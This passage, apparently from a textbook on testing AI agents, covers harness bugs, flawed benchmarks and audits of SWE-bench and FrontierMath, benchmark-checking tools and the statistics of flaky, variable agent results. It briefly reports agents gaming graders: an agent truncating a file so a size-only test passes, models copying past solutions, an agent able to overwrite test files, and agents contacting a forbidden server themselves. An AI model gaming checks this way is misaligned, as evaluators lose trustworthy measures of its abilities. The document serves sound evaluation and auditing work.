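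One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, which already had tests checking that passwords stayed out of the page content given to the model. When the agent saved its history to a file, it was supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders. It did this for simple values but missed a secret in a list inside another list. The test that caught the bug had to build a realistic history containing such a list, save it to a file and search the file for the secret.

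HarnessTester did less well on 250 old bugs that developers had already fixed. The researchers gave the program the function or class that contained each bug, but not a description of what was wrong. It wrote tests that failed because of the bug in 43 cases, compared with 2 for the best existing tool. It missed the other 207 despite having their locations.

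## Checking benchmarks and evaluation software for errors

The agent harness is not the only ordinary code in an AI evaluation. The evaluation harness is code too, and so are the scripts that set up the tasks and judge the results. HarnessTester found 122 bugs in popular agents, and there is no obvious reason why the programs that grade agents should have fewer. The argument for testing them is short:

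1. A score is the output of software. If the refund agent scores 82%, the number comes from programs that created the orders, played the customer, read the payment records and counted the passes.
2. Software has defects.
3. A defect in the evaluation can make the score wrong, so somebody needs to test the evaluation as well as the agent.

Checking benchmarks for errors matters most when wrong scores would otherwise go unnoticed, which is often the case. Customers complain when a website charges the wrong price, but nobody complains about a wrong score, and a score of 94% looks no more suspicious than one of 65%. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, points out that every run uses the benchmark's oracle but nobody tests it, because people treat its verdict as the definition of success.

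Some benchmark errors affect every system equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but others change the ranking. Nobody can tell which kind an error is without correcting it and scoring the systems again.

### Bad tasks, wrong oracles, broken environments and harness bugs

A *bad task* asks for something impossible, contradictory or unclear. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private. The first sample problem it published contained a formula that made no sense. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the problem's author confirmed the mistake after a reader spotted it. Apparently nobody had reported it before.

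A *wrong oracle* misjudges the answer to a reasonable task. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The official tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many valid solutions fail only because they don't have a function with this name.

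In a *broken environment*, the agent's surroundings are faulty. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks depend on live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on these tasks by 28 percentage points. An environment can also give away the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

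A *harness bug* is a defect in the evaluation harness itself. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe one in a harness they built to compare agents on machine-learning research. Half of the harness was written in Python and half in Go. A default value in one half hid the verdict from the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output missed the bug, and the developers found it only by combing through the database.

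The type of error determines who has to fix it, but some errors fit more than one type. A SWE-bench Verified task about the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem, but its tests check the solutions to three. The benchmark's makers could fix this by expanding the description or removing tests. In February 2026, OpenAI blamed such mismatches on the tests, which it called "wide", but by July it was calling the mismatches "underspecified prompts".

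### Three audits and what they counted

OpenAI and Epoch AI published three large audits in 2026. The reported error rates were high, but the audits differed in how they selected tasks and what they counted.

| Benchmark | How the auditors chose tasks | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or description |
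| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged | About 30% of the 731 were broken |
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review of the benchmark, followed by human review | 42% of all problems needed correction or removal |

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks, demanded something the description did not mention in 18.8%, and had other faults in 5.1%. In total, 82 tasks were flawed, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

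The 59.4% is high partly because of how OpenAI chose the tasks. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so a sample of tasks that a model often fails will contain many such tests. The same sample will contain few tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass those.

Flawed tasks also matter more as models improve. By the time of the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved. The 82 flawed tasks could account for many of these, but not all, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks whose flaws should have made them almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the setting from the software's release notes. A flawed test can therefore reward a model for having been trained on the answer.

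SWE-bench Verified was itself the result of an earlier effort to remove flawed tasks. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to select the 500, but at least 82 of the selected tasks were still flawed.

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). The paper's estimate that 30% of the benchmark is broken lies between these two figures.

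Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet the best had already reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, and a model may guess or remember what the others require. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure at least partly because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

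Epoch AI first used AI systems to look for errors in FrontierMath. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI systems had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these errors were probably real. Human reviewers then checked the dataset, and Epoch AI announced an update that dealt with errors in 42% of problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, 7 were removed and 12 were corrected.

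Models scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarizes Epoch AI's posts. These errors mainly made every model look worse than it was.

These rates don't apply to benchmarks in general, because auditors tend to examine benchmarks whose results look suspicious, and because the kinds of error depend on where the tasks come from. OpenAI traces many flaws in the coding benchmarks to tests that programmers wrote to check a single change. Mathematicians who write original problems make different mistakes. A multiple-choice benchmark has no test code that could be too strict, but its answer key may be wrong. Estimating a benchmark's error rate requires examining a random sample of its tasks, including ones that models pass.

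### Solutions that pass but are wrong

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, where a benchmark counts an incorrect solution as successful. They took 4,487 successful attempts by AI agents at tasks from five coding benchmarks and checked whether each solution did what the task required. They rejected 1,545 (34.4%), which lowered the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

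In one case, an agent had to produce a smaller compressed file. It cut off the end of the file, which made the file unreadable, but the attempt passed because the official test compared only the sizes.

TestJack is a program in which a language model reads the task and the agent's solution, then writes new tests for requirements that the solution may have missed. TestJack keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. If the agent's solution fails, another language model checks that the task required the behaviour being tested, because a reference solution contains many arbitrary choices, such as the name `get_annotation`, and an agent shouldn't fail for choosing differently. The method still relies on the reference solution being right and on the second model reading the task correctly.

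TestJack can only lower a score because it examines only passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it mostly found reasons why scores should be higher. The two results are compatible, but neither shows whether coding benchmarks overstate or understate ability overall. To find out, the same reviewers would need to examine both passes and failures from the same benchmark.

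### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the lessons from such errors into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based it on earlier reports of flaws, their own experience of building benchmarks, and a study of 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that have won academic awards. The checklist has three parts:

- *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to measure. Checks include whether the harness clears away everything left over from the previous task, whether the agent can get at the answers, and whether a program can solve the task automatically, which proves that it is solvable.
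- *Outcome validity* means that the benchmark reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. For example, a grader that searches for a phrase must notice the word "not" in front of it, and must not accept a reply that lists every possible answer.
- *Reporting* covers what the makers publish, such as the harness, the statistical uncertainty, the known flaws and the score of a trivial agent for comparison.

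Of the ten benchmarks checked, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows some of the flaws and how much they could change a score.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Some requests are impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
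| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and its AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark | For one type of attack, the grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

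τ-bench simulates customer service and is the closest of these to the refund agent. A customer may ask to change a ticket that does not allow changes, and the right result is an unchanged database. An agent that sends nothing also leaves the database unchanged. With 38%, this empty agent beat one that used the GPT-4o model and scored 35%. A grader could fix this by also requiring the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible.

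The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score a cheating agent could get. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining programs that AI systems had actually written, so real results were too high. A benchmark's makers should fix both flaws, but only the KernelBench flaw is direct evidence that past conclusions were wrong.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench. One of its attacks succeeds if the agent makes a website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this task suspiciously often, and it turned out that they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this route reduced their success rate by 10 points.

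### Language models as benchmark auditors

Much of this auditing consists of comparing documents that are supposed to agree. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to make these comparisons. For each task, the model reads the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the description of the environment, and lists any contradictions. BenchGuard does not read the harness that runs the tasks, so it would probably miss a bug like the one Gilda and Gilda found.

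BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the agent had to write chemical formulas in SMILES notation, but the grading script checked for drug names. The creators and nine subject experts had reviewed these tasks several times. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know the intended solution don't notice what the instruction leaves out.

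The 12 confirmed defects don't show how many others BenchGuard missed. Tu and colleagues tested this on 50 biology tasks from BIXBench, in which independent experts had already found 24 problems. Five language models together found 20 of the 24, while the best single model found 13. The models also found that one reference solution silently dropped two samples from the data, which the experts had missed.

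Checking all 50 tasks with the five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. But the models produced 383 findings, including many duplicates, and an expert still has to decide which are real. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 findings that matched none of the problems the experts had found, and identified five tasks with strong signs of further errors. This took them less than an hour, but they already knew the benchmark well.

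### Testing a grader with known answers

A tester can also give the grader submissions whose correct verdict she already knows, because reading the files can't show everything that happens when it runs. She needs at least an empty answer, a wrong answer and a right one. Suppose the refund agent should pay $80 for the dented kettle, and the shop has two faulty graders.

| Submission | Correct verdict | Grader that looks for "refunded" in the reply | Grader that looks for any $80 payment |
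|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Writes "I have refunded $80" but pays nothing | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Pays $80 to another customer and writes nothing | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
| Pays the right customer and writes "I have refunded $80" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pays the right customer and writes "We've sent the $80 back" | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

Both graders correctly score the empty answer and the standard correct answer. Only a carefully chosen wrong answer reveals the error in the second grader, just as a boundary test reveals a wrong limit in a program.

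Mutation testing can be applied to an evaluation. The tester damages a correct submission in a known way and checks that the grader's verdict changes. She can also plant a fault in the grader, for example by making it pass everything, and see whether the fault is revealed by any of the submissions whose correct verdict she already knows. If not, she needs more of these submissions.

### An agent benchmark as the system under test

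Chen applied both methods to τ-bench. He wrote eight checks for its oracle. Five describe how any oracle should behave:

- Calling the oracle does not change the data that it is judging.
- Calling it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same data.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which the harness scores the attempts.
- If the oracle crashes halfway, it restores the data and reports the crash.
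- When a conversation ends, the data stays as the agent left it.

The other three checks use cases where we already know whether the result should be a pass or a fail. An agent that does nothing, or only says the right words, must fail. The reference solution must pass, and so must the right answer in an accepted alternative spelling.

To test these checks, Chen planted faults of seven types in three oracles: those for τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, and one for a small artificial example. This gave 57 faulty oracles that behaved differently from the correct version, and the checks caught 54. The three they missed, one from each original oracle, had the same fault, which hid the oracle's crashes and so caused the check for crashes to be treated as not applicable. Chen wrote all the faults himself, so 54 out of 57 doesn't predict how many unknown defects the checks would catch.

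The study began with a real defect. To judge an attempt, τ-bench's oracle resets the database, carries out the reference solution and records the result for comparison, but it never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in τ-bench's own harness, which doesn't use the database again after scoring. Chen's harness, however, scored each attempt again after the conversation ended. By then, the database contained the reference solution's result, so his harness compared that result with itself and nearly always found a match.

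Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database instead of running 4,320 new conversations, because the models give different replies each time. All 33,402 responses from the agents' tools matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate. The number of attempts with the right final database fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

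| Agent's model | Faulty score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The correction moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. Its original lead was small enough to be due to chance, but the corrected gap of 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus probably isn't. The defect was therefore more unfair to some of the four models than to others, and the original ranking would have misled anyone who relied on it. The corrected scores don't show which Qwen model is best, since the top two are only 1.2 points apart. All the scores come from 30 shop tasks and one model provider.

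Testing either program alone would not have revealed the defect, because τ-bench's oracle returned correct verdicts and Chen's harness did what he had written it to do. An integration test that scored the same attempt twice would have exposed it, because the second verdict could differ from the first. This test and the check that the data stays as the agent left it need no language model or human judge, and Chen recommends running both after every change to a harness.

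His checks did not work on AppWorld, a second benchmark by other developers. To confirm that an oracle accepts a correct solution, a tester has to produce the correct final state, and AppWorld creates that state only inside its own program. Benchmark makers can avoid this problem by giving outside testers a way to run the reference solution.

Not every change in a score is an error. Chen also changed the language in which a simulated customer wrote and counted how often one agent got stuck sending nearly empty replies. With shop tasks, this happened in 6.5% of conversations in English and 13.2% in Chinese. With airline tasks, it happened in 9.7% in English and 4.3% in Chinese. An agent may behave differently in another language, so the oracle could be right every time. But someone who reported only one type of task could draw a conclusion about Chinese that the other type contradicts.

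### A harness that passed all its own checks

Evaluation software can have many tests and still be wrong. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a harness for agents that help banks look for faults in their credit models. Three early versions of the harness passed all their own checks.

| Version | Checks passed | Defects present | Example |
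|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | 3 | The wording of the records hinted at the answer |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | 5 | The comparison never ran the program under test, so it always passed |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | 1 | Missing answers did not count as failures |

Leaving crashed tasks out of the score is an easy mistake to introduce, and it can change the score a lot. Suppose an agent crashes on four of ten tasks and solves five of the other six. Its score is 50% if the crashes count as failures and 83% if the harness leaves them out.

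The checks missed these defects because they tested other things. The author found all nine by reviewing the design with AI assistance, then wrote 16 mutants, each reintroducing one of the old mistakes. Three mutants survived until he added checks aimed at them. The current version rejects all 16, which shows that these particular mistakes can't return unnoticed but is little evidence about other kinds of mistakes. When he planted three new hints at the answer in different words, the harness still passed all 64 of its current checks.

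He also tested the scoring rules with five simple scripts in place of agents. One gave ideal answers, and the other four had obvious faults, such as repeating what the bank's ordinary software had already reported or asking for more evidence in every case. A simple accuracy score gave all four faulty scripts 4 out of 6. His more detailed scoring distinguished between them and gave credit for new discoveries only to the ideal script. Nobody has yet used this harness to evaluate a real agent, so the results concern only the scoring. But a team that tries its scoring on scripts first can discover that a score is uninformative before paying for thousands of model calls.

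### The cost of checking and the cost of being wrong

Expert audits are expensive. One audit assigned six engineers to each of 138 tasks, for at least 828 reviews, and the other assigned five to each of 286, for 1,430. If each review took an hour, which is only a guess, the two audits would have needed more than a year of one person's working time. TestJack is also expensive when it examines every attempt. A cheaper version examines a random sample and reuses the tests it produces on other attempts at the same task. On three benchmarks, this version found 72.4% of the wrong passes for 15.4% of the cost.

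Other checks are so quick or inexpensive that there is little excuse for publishing a benchmark without them. A tester needs only a few minutes to submit an empty answer and score one attempt twice. These two tests would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's impossible tasks and the defect in Chen's harness. Running BenchGuard on 50 tasks costs less than $15, though an expert must also read the findings.

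How much more checking is worthwhile depends on how people will use the score. OpenAI uses benchmark results when it decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* argued in 2024 that such decisions require a careful examination of the evaluations, because a flawed one can make a model look more or less capable than it is. An underestimate is dangerous in these decisions because a company could release a model with a hazardous ability that a flawed test missed. Months of expert review are easy to justify for such an evaluation.

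The shop has less at stake, but a wrong choice could still cost it more than the checks. If it had picked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because of the faulty scores, and the 8.8-point gap also held for its own 40,000 refund requests, it would have about 3,500 more failures than with Qwen3.7-Plus. The gap might well be different for another shop's tasks, but a day spent checking the grader would cost much less than even a tenth of those failures. The shop could have two colleagues read every task on which the candidate agents get different results, and doesn't need six engineers to review each task.

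A drawback of corrections is that scores from before and after a change are no longer comparable. Epoch AI handles this as software developers do, with version numbers and a public list of changes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could work with tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it. Epoch AI numbered the new version 1.1.0 and reran a selection of the best recent models.

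## Repeated runs and regression testing

Epoch AI reran recent models after changing its evaluation software, just as programmers rerun tests after changing a program. A test rerun to check whether a change has broken something that worked is called a *regression test*. If a programmer speeds up `next_date` and the test for 28 February 1900 starts to fail, the new code almost certainly caused the failure, because nothing else has changed.

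Most teams automate this with *continuous integration*. A server runs the test suite whenever a programmer submits a change and often blocks the change if any test fails. This works well when a failed test means the change broke something. With the refund agent, a failed test may mean only that the model produced a different reply this time.

### Flaky tests in ordinary software

Software testers dealt with inconsistent results long before language models. A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the code or the test. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. A typical project had about 1,000 tests, so around 15 could fail even when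 the code was fine. Google's engineers kept repairing flaky tests, but new ones appeared about as fast.

Other estimates are lower. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites academic studies in which 0.5% to 1% of tests were flaky. The rate depends partly on how long the tests are observed, because a test that fails once in 1,000 runs can look reliable for weeks. It also depends on the kind of test. At Google, 1.65% of all tests were flaky, compared with 25.46% of those that used an Android emulator. The size of a test predicted flakiness better than the tool it used, which suggests that evaluations of whole agents are likely to be flaky, since they are very large tests.

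*Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) examined 559 reports of flaky tests that developers of the database SAP HANA had fixed. The most common cause, at 23%, was concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. Timeouts caused 16%, and brittle oracles caused 10%, such as a test that expected results in a particular order when the database could return them in any order. In 6% of the reports, the database itself had a defect, so a team that ignores its flaky tests will sometimes miss a real defect.

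The usual remedy is to run a failed test again. SAP HANA's system reruns it three times. At Google, developers could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco points out that a 15-minute test therefore takes 45 minutes to reveal a real fault. According to *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), Google uses 2–16% of its testing budget to rerun flaky tests. Google also quarantines very flaky tests so that they no longer block changes, but this can hide a real defect. The better remedy is to remove the cause, for example by clearing the database between tests or accepting results in any order.

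Rerunning a test until it passes assumes that the program is fine and the test is unreliable. That assumption is dangerous for an agent, because the agent's own unreliability also affects customers. If the refund agent skipped the identity check in half of its conversations, a test that reported a problem only after three failures in a row would catch it one time in eight.

### Why AI output varies

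A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks a less likely option. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one, which in theory gives the same reply every time.

Small numerical differences can still change the reply. Computers round results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A supplier's servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply then depends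 on that word.

Berndt and colleagues measured some of this variation while sorting their reports. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to choose a cause for each report from a fixed list, five times each, at temperature 0. Each model gave the same answer in four of the five attempts for more than 88% of reports. The answers therefore varied somewhat even with fixed settings and only a single category to choose. A refund conversation has many more points where two runs can diverge.

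An agent's environment changes too. A search may return a different web page, a tool may time out, or the supplier may update the model without telling customers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares the effect to flaky tests and notes that a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect, chance, the environment or a combination of these. It also finds that current testing frameworks offer little help with replaying a failed run.

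An agent's wording can vary between runs even when it succeeds every time. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) ran five models 1,050 times each. Mistral-Large-3's outputs averaged 561 tokens (words or parts of words), with a standard deviation of 346. He takes this as evidence of randomness, although part of the spread must come from mixing three kinds of task. In his later comparison of testing methods, every run passed despite the differences in output. The shop should therefore measure how often the agent gets the refund right, not how often it repeats itself word for word.

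### From a single verdict to a pass rate

Suppose the shop has 20 independent tests and the agent passes each one 90% of the time. The chance that all 20 pass in one run of the suite is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

A server that requires every test to pass would block about seven out of eight changes, including harmless ones. Even if the agent passed each test 99% of the time, the suite would fail on 18% of its runs. A single run can also miss a real problem. If a change reduces the agent's pass rate on one task from 90% to 50%, the agent will still pass it half the time.

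The alternative is to run many trials and report a pass rate with a *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula does. For an observed pass rate *p* in *n* runs, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of at least 85%. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above 85%, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

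| Passes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both pass rates are uncertain. To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

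The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives about 680 independent runs of each version.

| True pass rate falls from 90% to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 60 |
| 80% | About 200 |
| 85% | About 680 |
| 89% | About 14,700 |

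A small test suite can detect a large drop in performance but not a slight one. If a team runs 50 tasks before and after editing a prompt and the score falls from 90% to 86%, the team has learned almost nothing about whether the edit did harm.

### Paired comparisons and related tasks

The shop can often manage with fewer runs by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose it tries 300 tasks once with each version.

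| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 245 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 20 |

The old version passes 270 tasks and the new one 255, a fall of five percentage points. If the shop treated these as two unrelated samples, the uncertainty would be about 5.3 points either way, so there might be no real fall. A *paired comparison* uses only the 35 tasks on which the versions' results differ. The new version fails 25 of these and passes 10, which reduces the uncertainty to about 3.8 points and makes a real fall likely. Pairing helps because it removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others for both versions.

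Related tasks have the opposite effect. If the 300 tasks consist of 60 situations with five wordings each, an agent that misunderstands a situation may fail all five. Statisticians call such groups clusters. For clusters of *m* tasks whose results have a correlation of *r*, the number of tasks is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent ones. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tasks are worth 100. The uncertainty in a 90% pass rate grows from about 3.4 points to 5.9. Running 30 tasks ten times each has a similar problem. It gives a good estimate for those 30 tasks, but a much poorer one for requests that aren't in the suite.

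Ordinary flaky tests also cluster. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analysed 10,000 test suite runs from 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the flaky tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. Fixing one shared cause may therefore repair a whole group.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, address another common mistake, which is to pick the best of several designs and then report its score on the same tasks. That score is probably too high, because the best design won partly by luck. They instead choose a design on one set of tasks and check it on another. In a study with 480 attempts at τ-bench, a gain of 3.75 points on the first set vanished on the second. They also found that with 40 clusters, intervals based on the normal distribution were too narrow, so a team with few groups of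 tasks should be more cautious than the standard formula suggests.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

In *sequential testing*, a team updates a score after each run and stops when the score crosses a limit, so it doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is the classic method. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent's pass rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%, and it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop.

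The score starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, because failures are twice as likely at the lower pass rate. Each pass subtracts ln(0.90/0.80), or 0.12. The shop stops and accepts the agent when the score reaches ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and stops and reports a regression when it reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. It therefore accepts an agent that passes its first 20 runs and rejects one that fails its first five.

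If the true rate is exactly 90% or 80%, the test takes roughly 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. If the true rate is near 85%, the test takes about 80 runs on average and either verdict is possible. The shop can't get the same benefit by recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping when it likes the result, because an ordinary interval, unlike Wald's limits, doesn't account for the added chance of a false alarm with each look.

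### AgentAssay

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's open-source tool, combines these methods into a procedure for deciding whether to release a new version of an agent:

1. The developer writes test scenarios, each with an input, the properties expected of the result, and an evaluator that returns pass or fail.
2. The tool runs each scenario repeatedly and uses the Wilson interval to reach a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.
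3. To detect a regression, it compares the new results with saved ones. It reports a failure only if the fall is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and it corrects for the number of scenarios, since many comparisons produce more false alarms.
4. Sequential testing stops the runs early.
5. The tool summarises each run as a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost. A statistical test then looks for differences between the average fingerprints of two versions, even if both pass every scenario.
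6. Ten trial runs show how much the agent varies, and the tool sets the number of further runs accordingly.
7. Where possible, the tool analyses recorded runs instead of making new ones.
8. It allows the release, blocks it or refers it to a person.

Bhardwaj tested the cost savings with four models and three kinds of agent.

| Method | Average runs | Average cost | Saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
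| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | – | 0% |
| Sequential testing | 22 | $0.064 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Sequential testing with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 79.5% | 86% |
| Full system | 0 | $0.00 | 100% | 94% |

Every run passed in the experiment that produced the 78% saving, so the sequential test stopped at the same early point each time, much as the example above stops after 20 passes. If the agent had failed occasionally, the test would have needed more runs and saved less. The baseline of 100 runs is also too small for comparing two versions. Bhardwaj's formula gives about 215 runs of each version to detect a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80% with his error rates.

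The power figures are harder to interpret. Ordinary pass-or-fail testing scored 0% because the pass rate never fell. The fingerprints did differ, but Bhardwaj had not planted any faults, so his results don't show whether the method finds harmful changes or just harmless ones. He says experiments with planted regressions are in preparation. The power figures in the text also differ from those in the table in several places.

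The 100% saving comes from analysing old recordings, which can't show how a new version behaves. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the new version needs live runs, and only the old version's results can come from storage.

No one seems to have independently replicated these results. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also built the tool. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compare their method with AgentAssay in a table in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, but they did not rerun AgentAssay. The statistical methods in steps 2 to 4 are well established and don't depend on the AgentAssay experiments. The fingerprints need more evidence before a team relies on them to approve a release.

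### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's published success rate can vary greatly depending on whether it has to succeed once or every time. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, often written pass@k. Its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ, often written pass^k.

| Tries | At least one success, p = 90% | Success every time, p = 90% |
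|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 43.0% |

The first measure suits work where someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as a programmer choosing among several proposed fixes. The shop needs the second measure, because all eight customers with dented kettles should get their money. Google's rule for flaky tests, which accepts one pass in three runs, is a version of the first measure.

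The shop should calculate these rates separately for each task and then average them. Suppose the agent always passes half of its tasks and passes the other half 80% of the time. Its average pass rate is 90%. Raising that average to the eighth power gives a 43% chance of passing a task eight times in a row, but calculating the chance for each task and then averaging gives 58%. The average pass rate doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few.

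### A layered suite for the refund agent

Most of these difficulties concern the model, so the shop can avoid them by testing everything else without it. Kohl and colleagues recommend adapting the *test automation pyramid* to agents. The pyramid has many unit tests, fewer integration tests and very few system tests, and each layer has to pass before the next one runs.

The lowest layer contains exact tests of ordinary code, such as the function that counts the 30 days and the rule that blocks refunds above $100 without approval. These tests give the same result every time, so one failure is enough to block a change. Zhang and colleagues built a layer like this for an agent that takes food and drink orders. Their layer ran 225 tests in 2.39 seconds with no model calls, while a single live conversation typically took 73 seconds.

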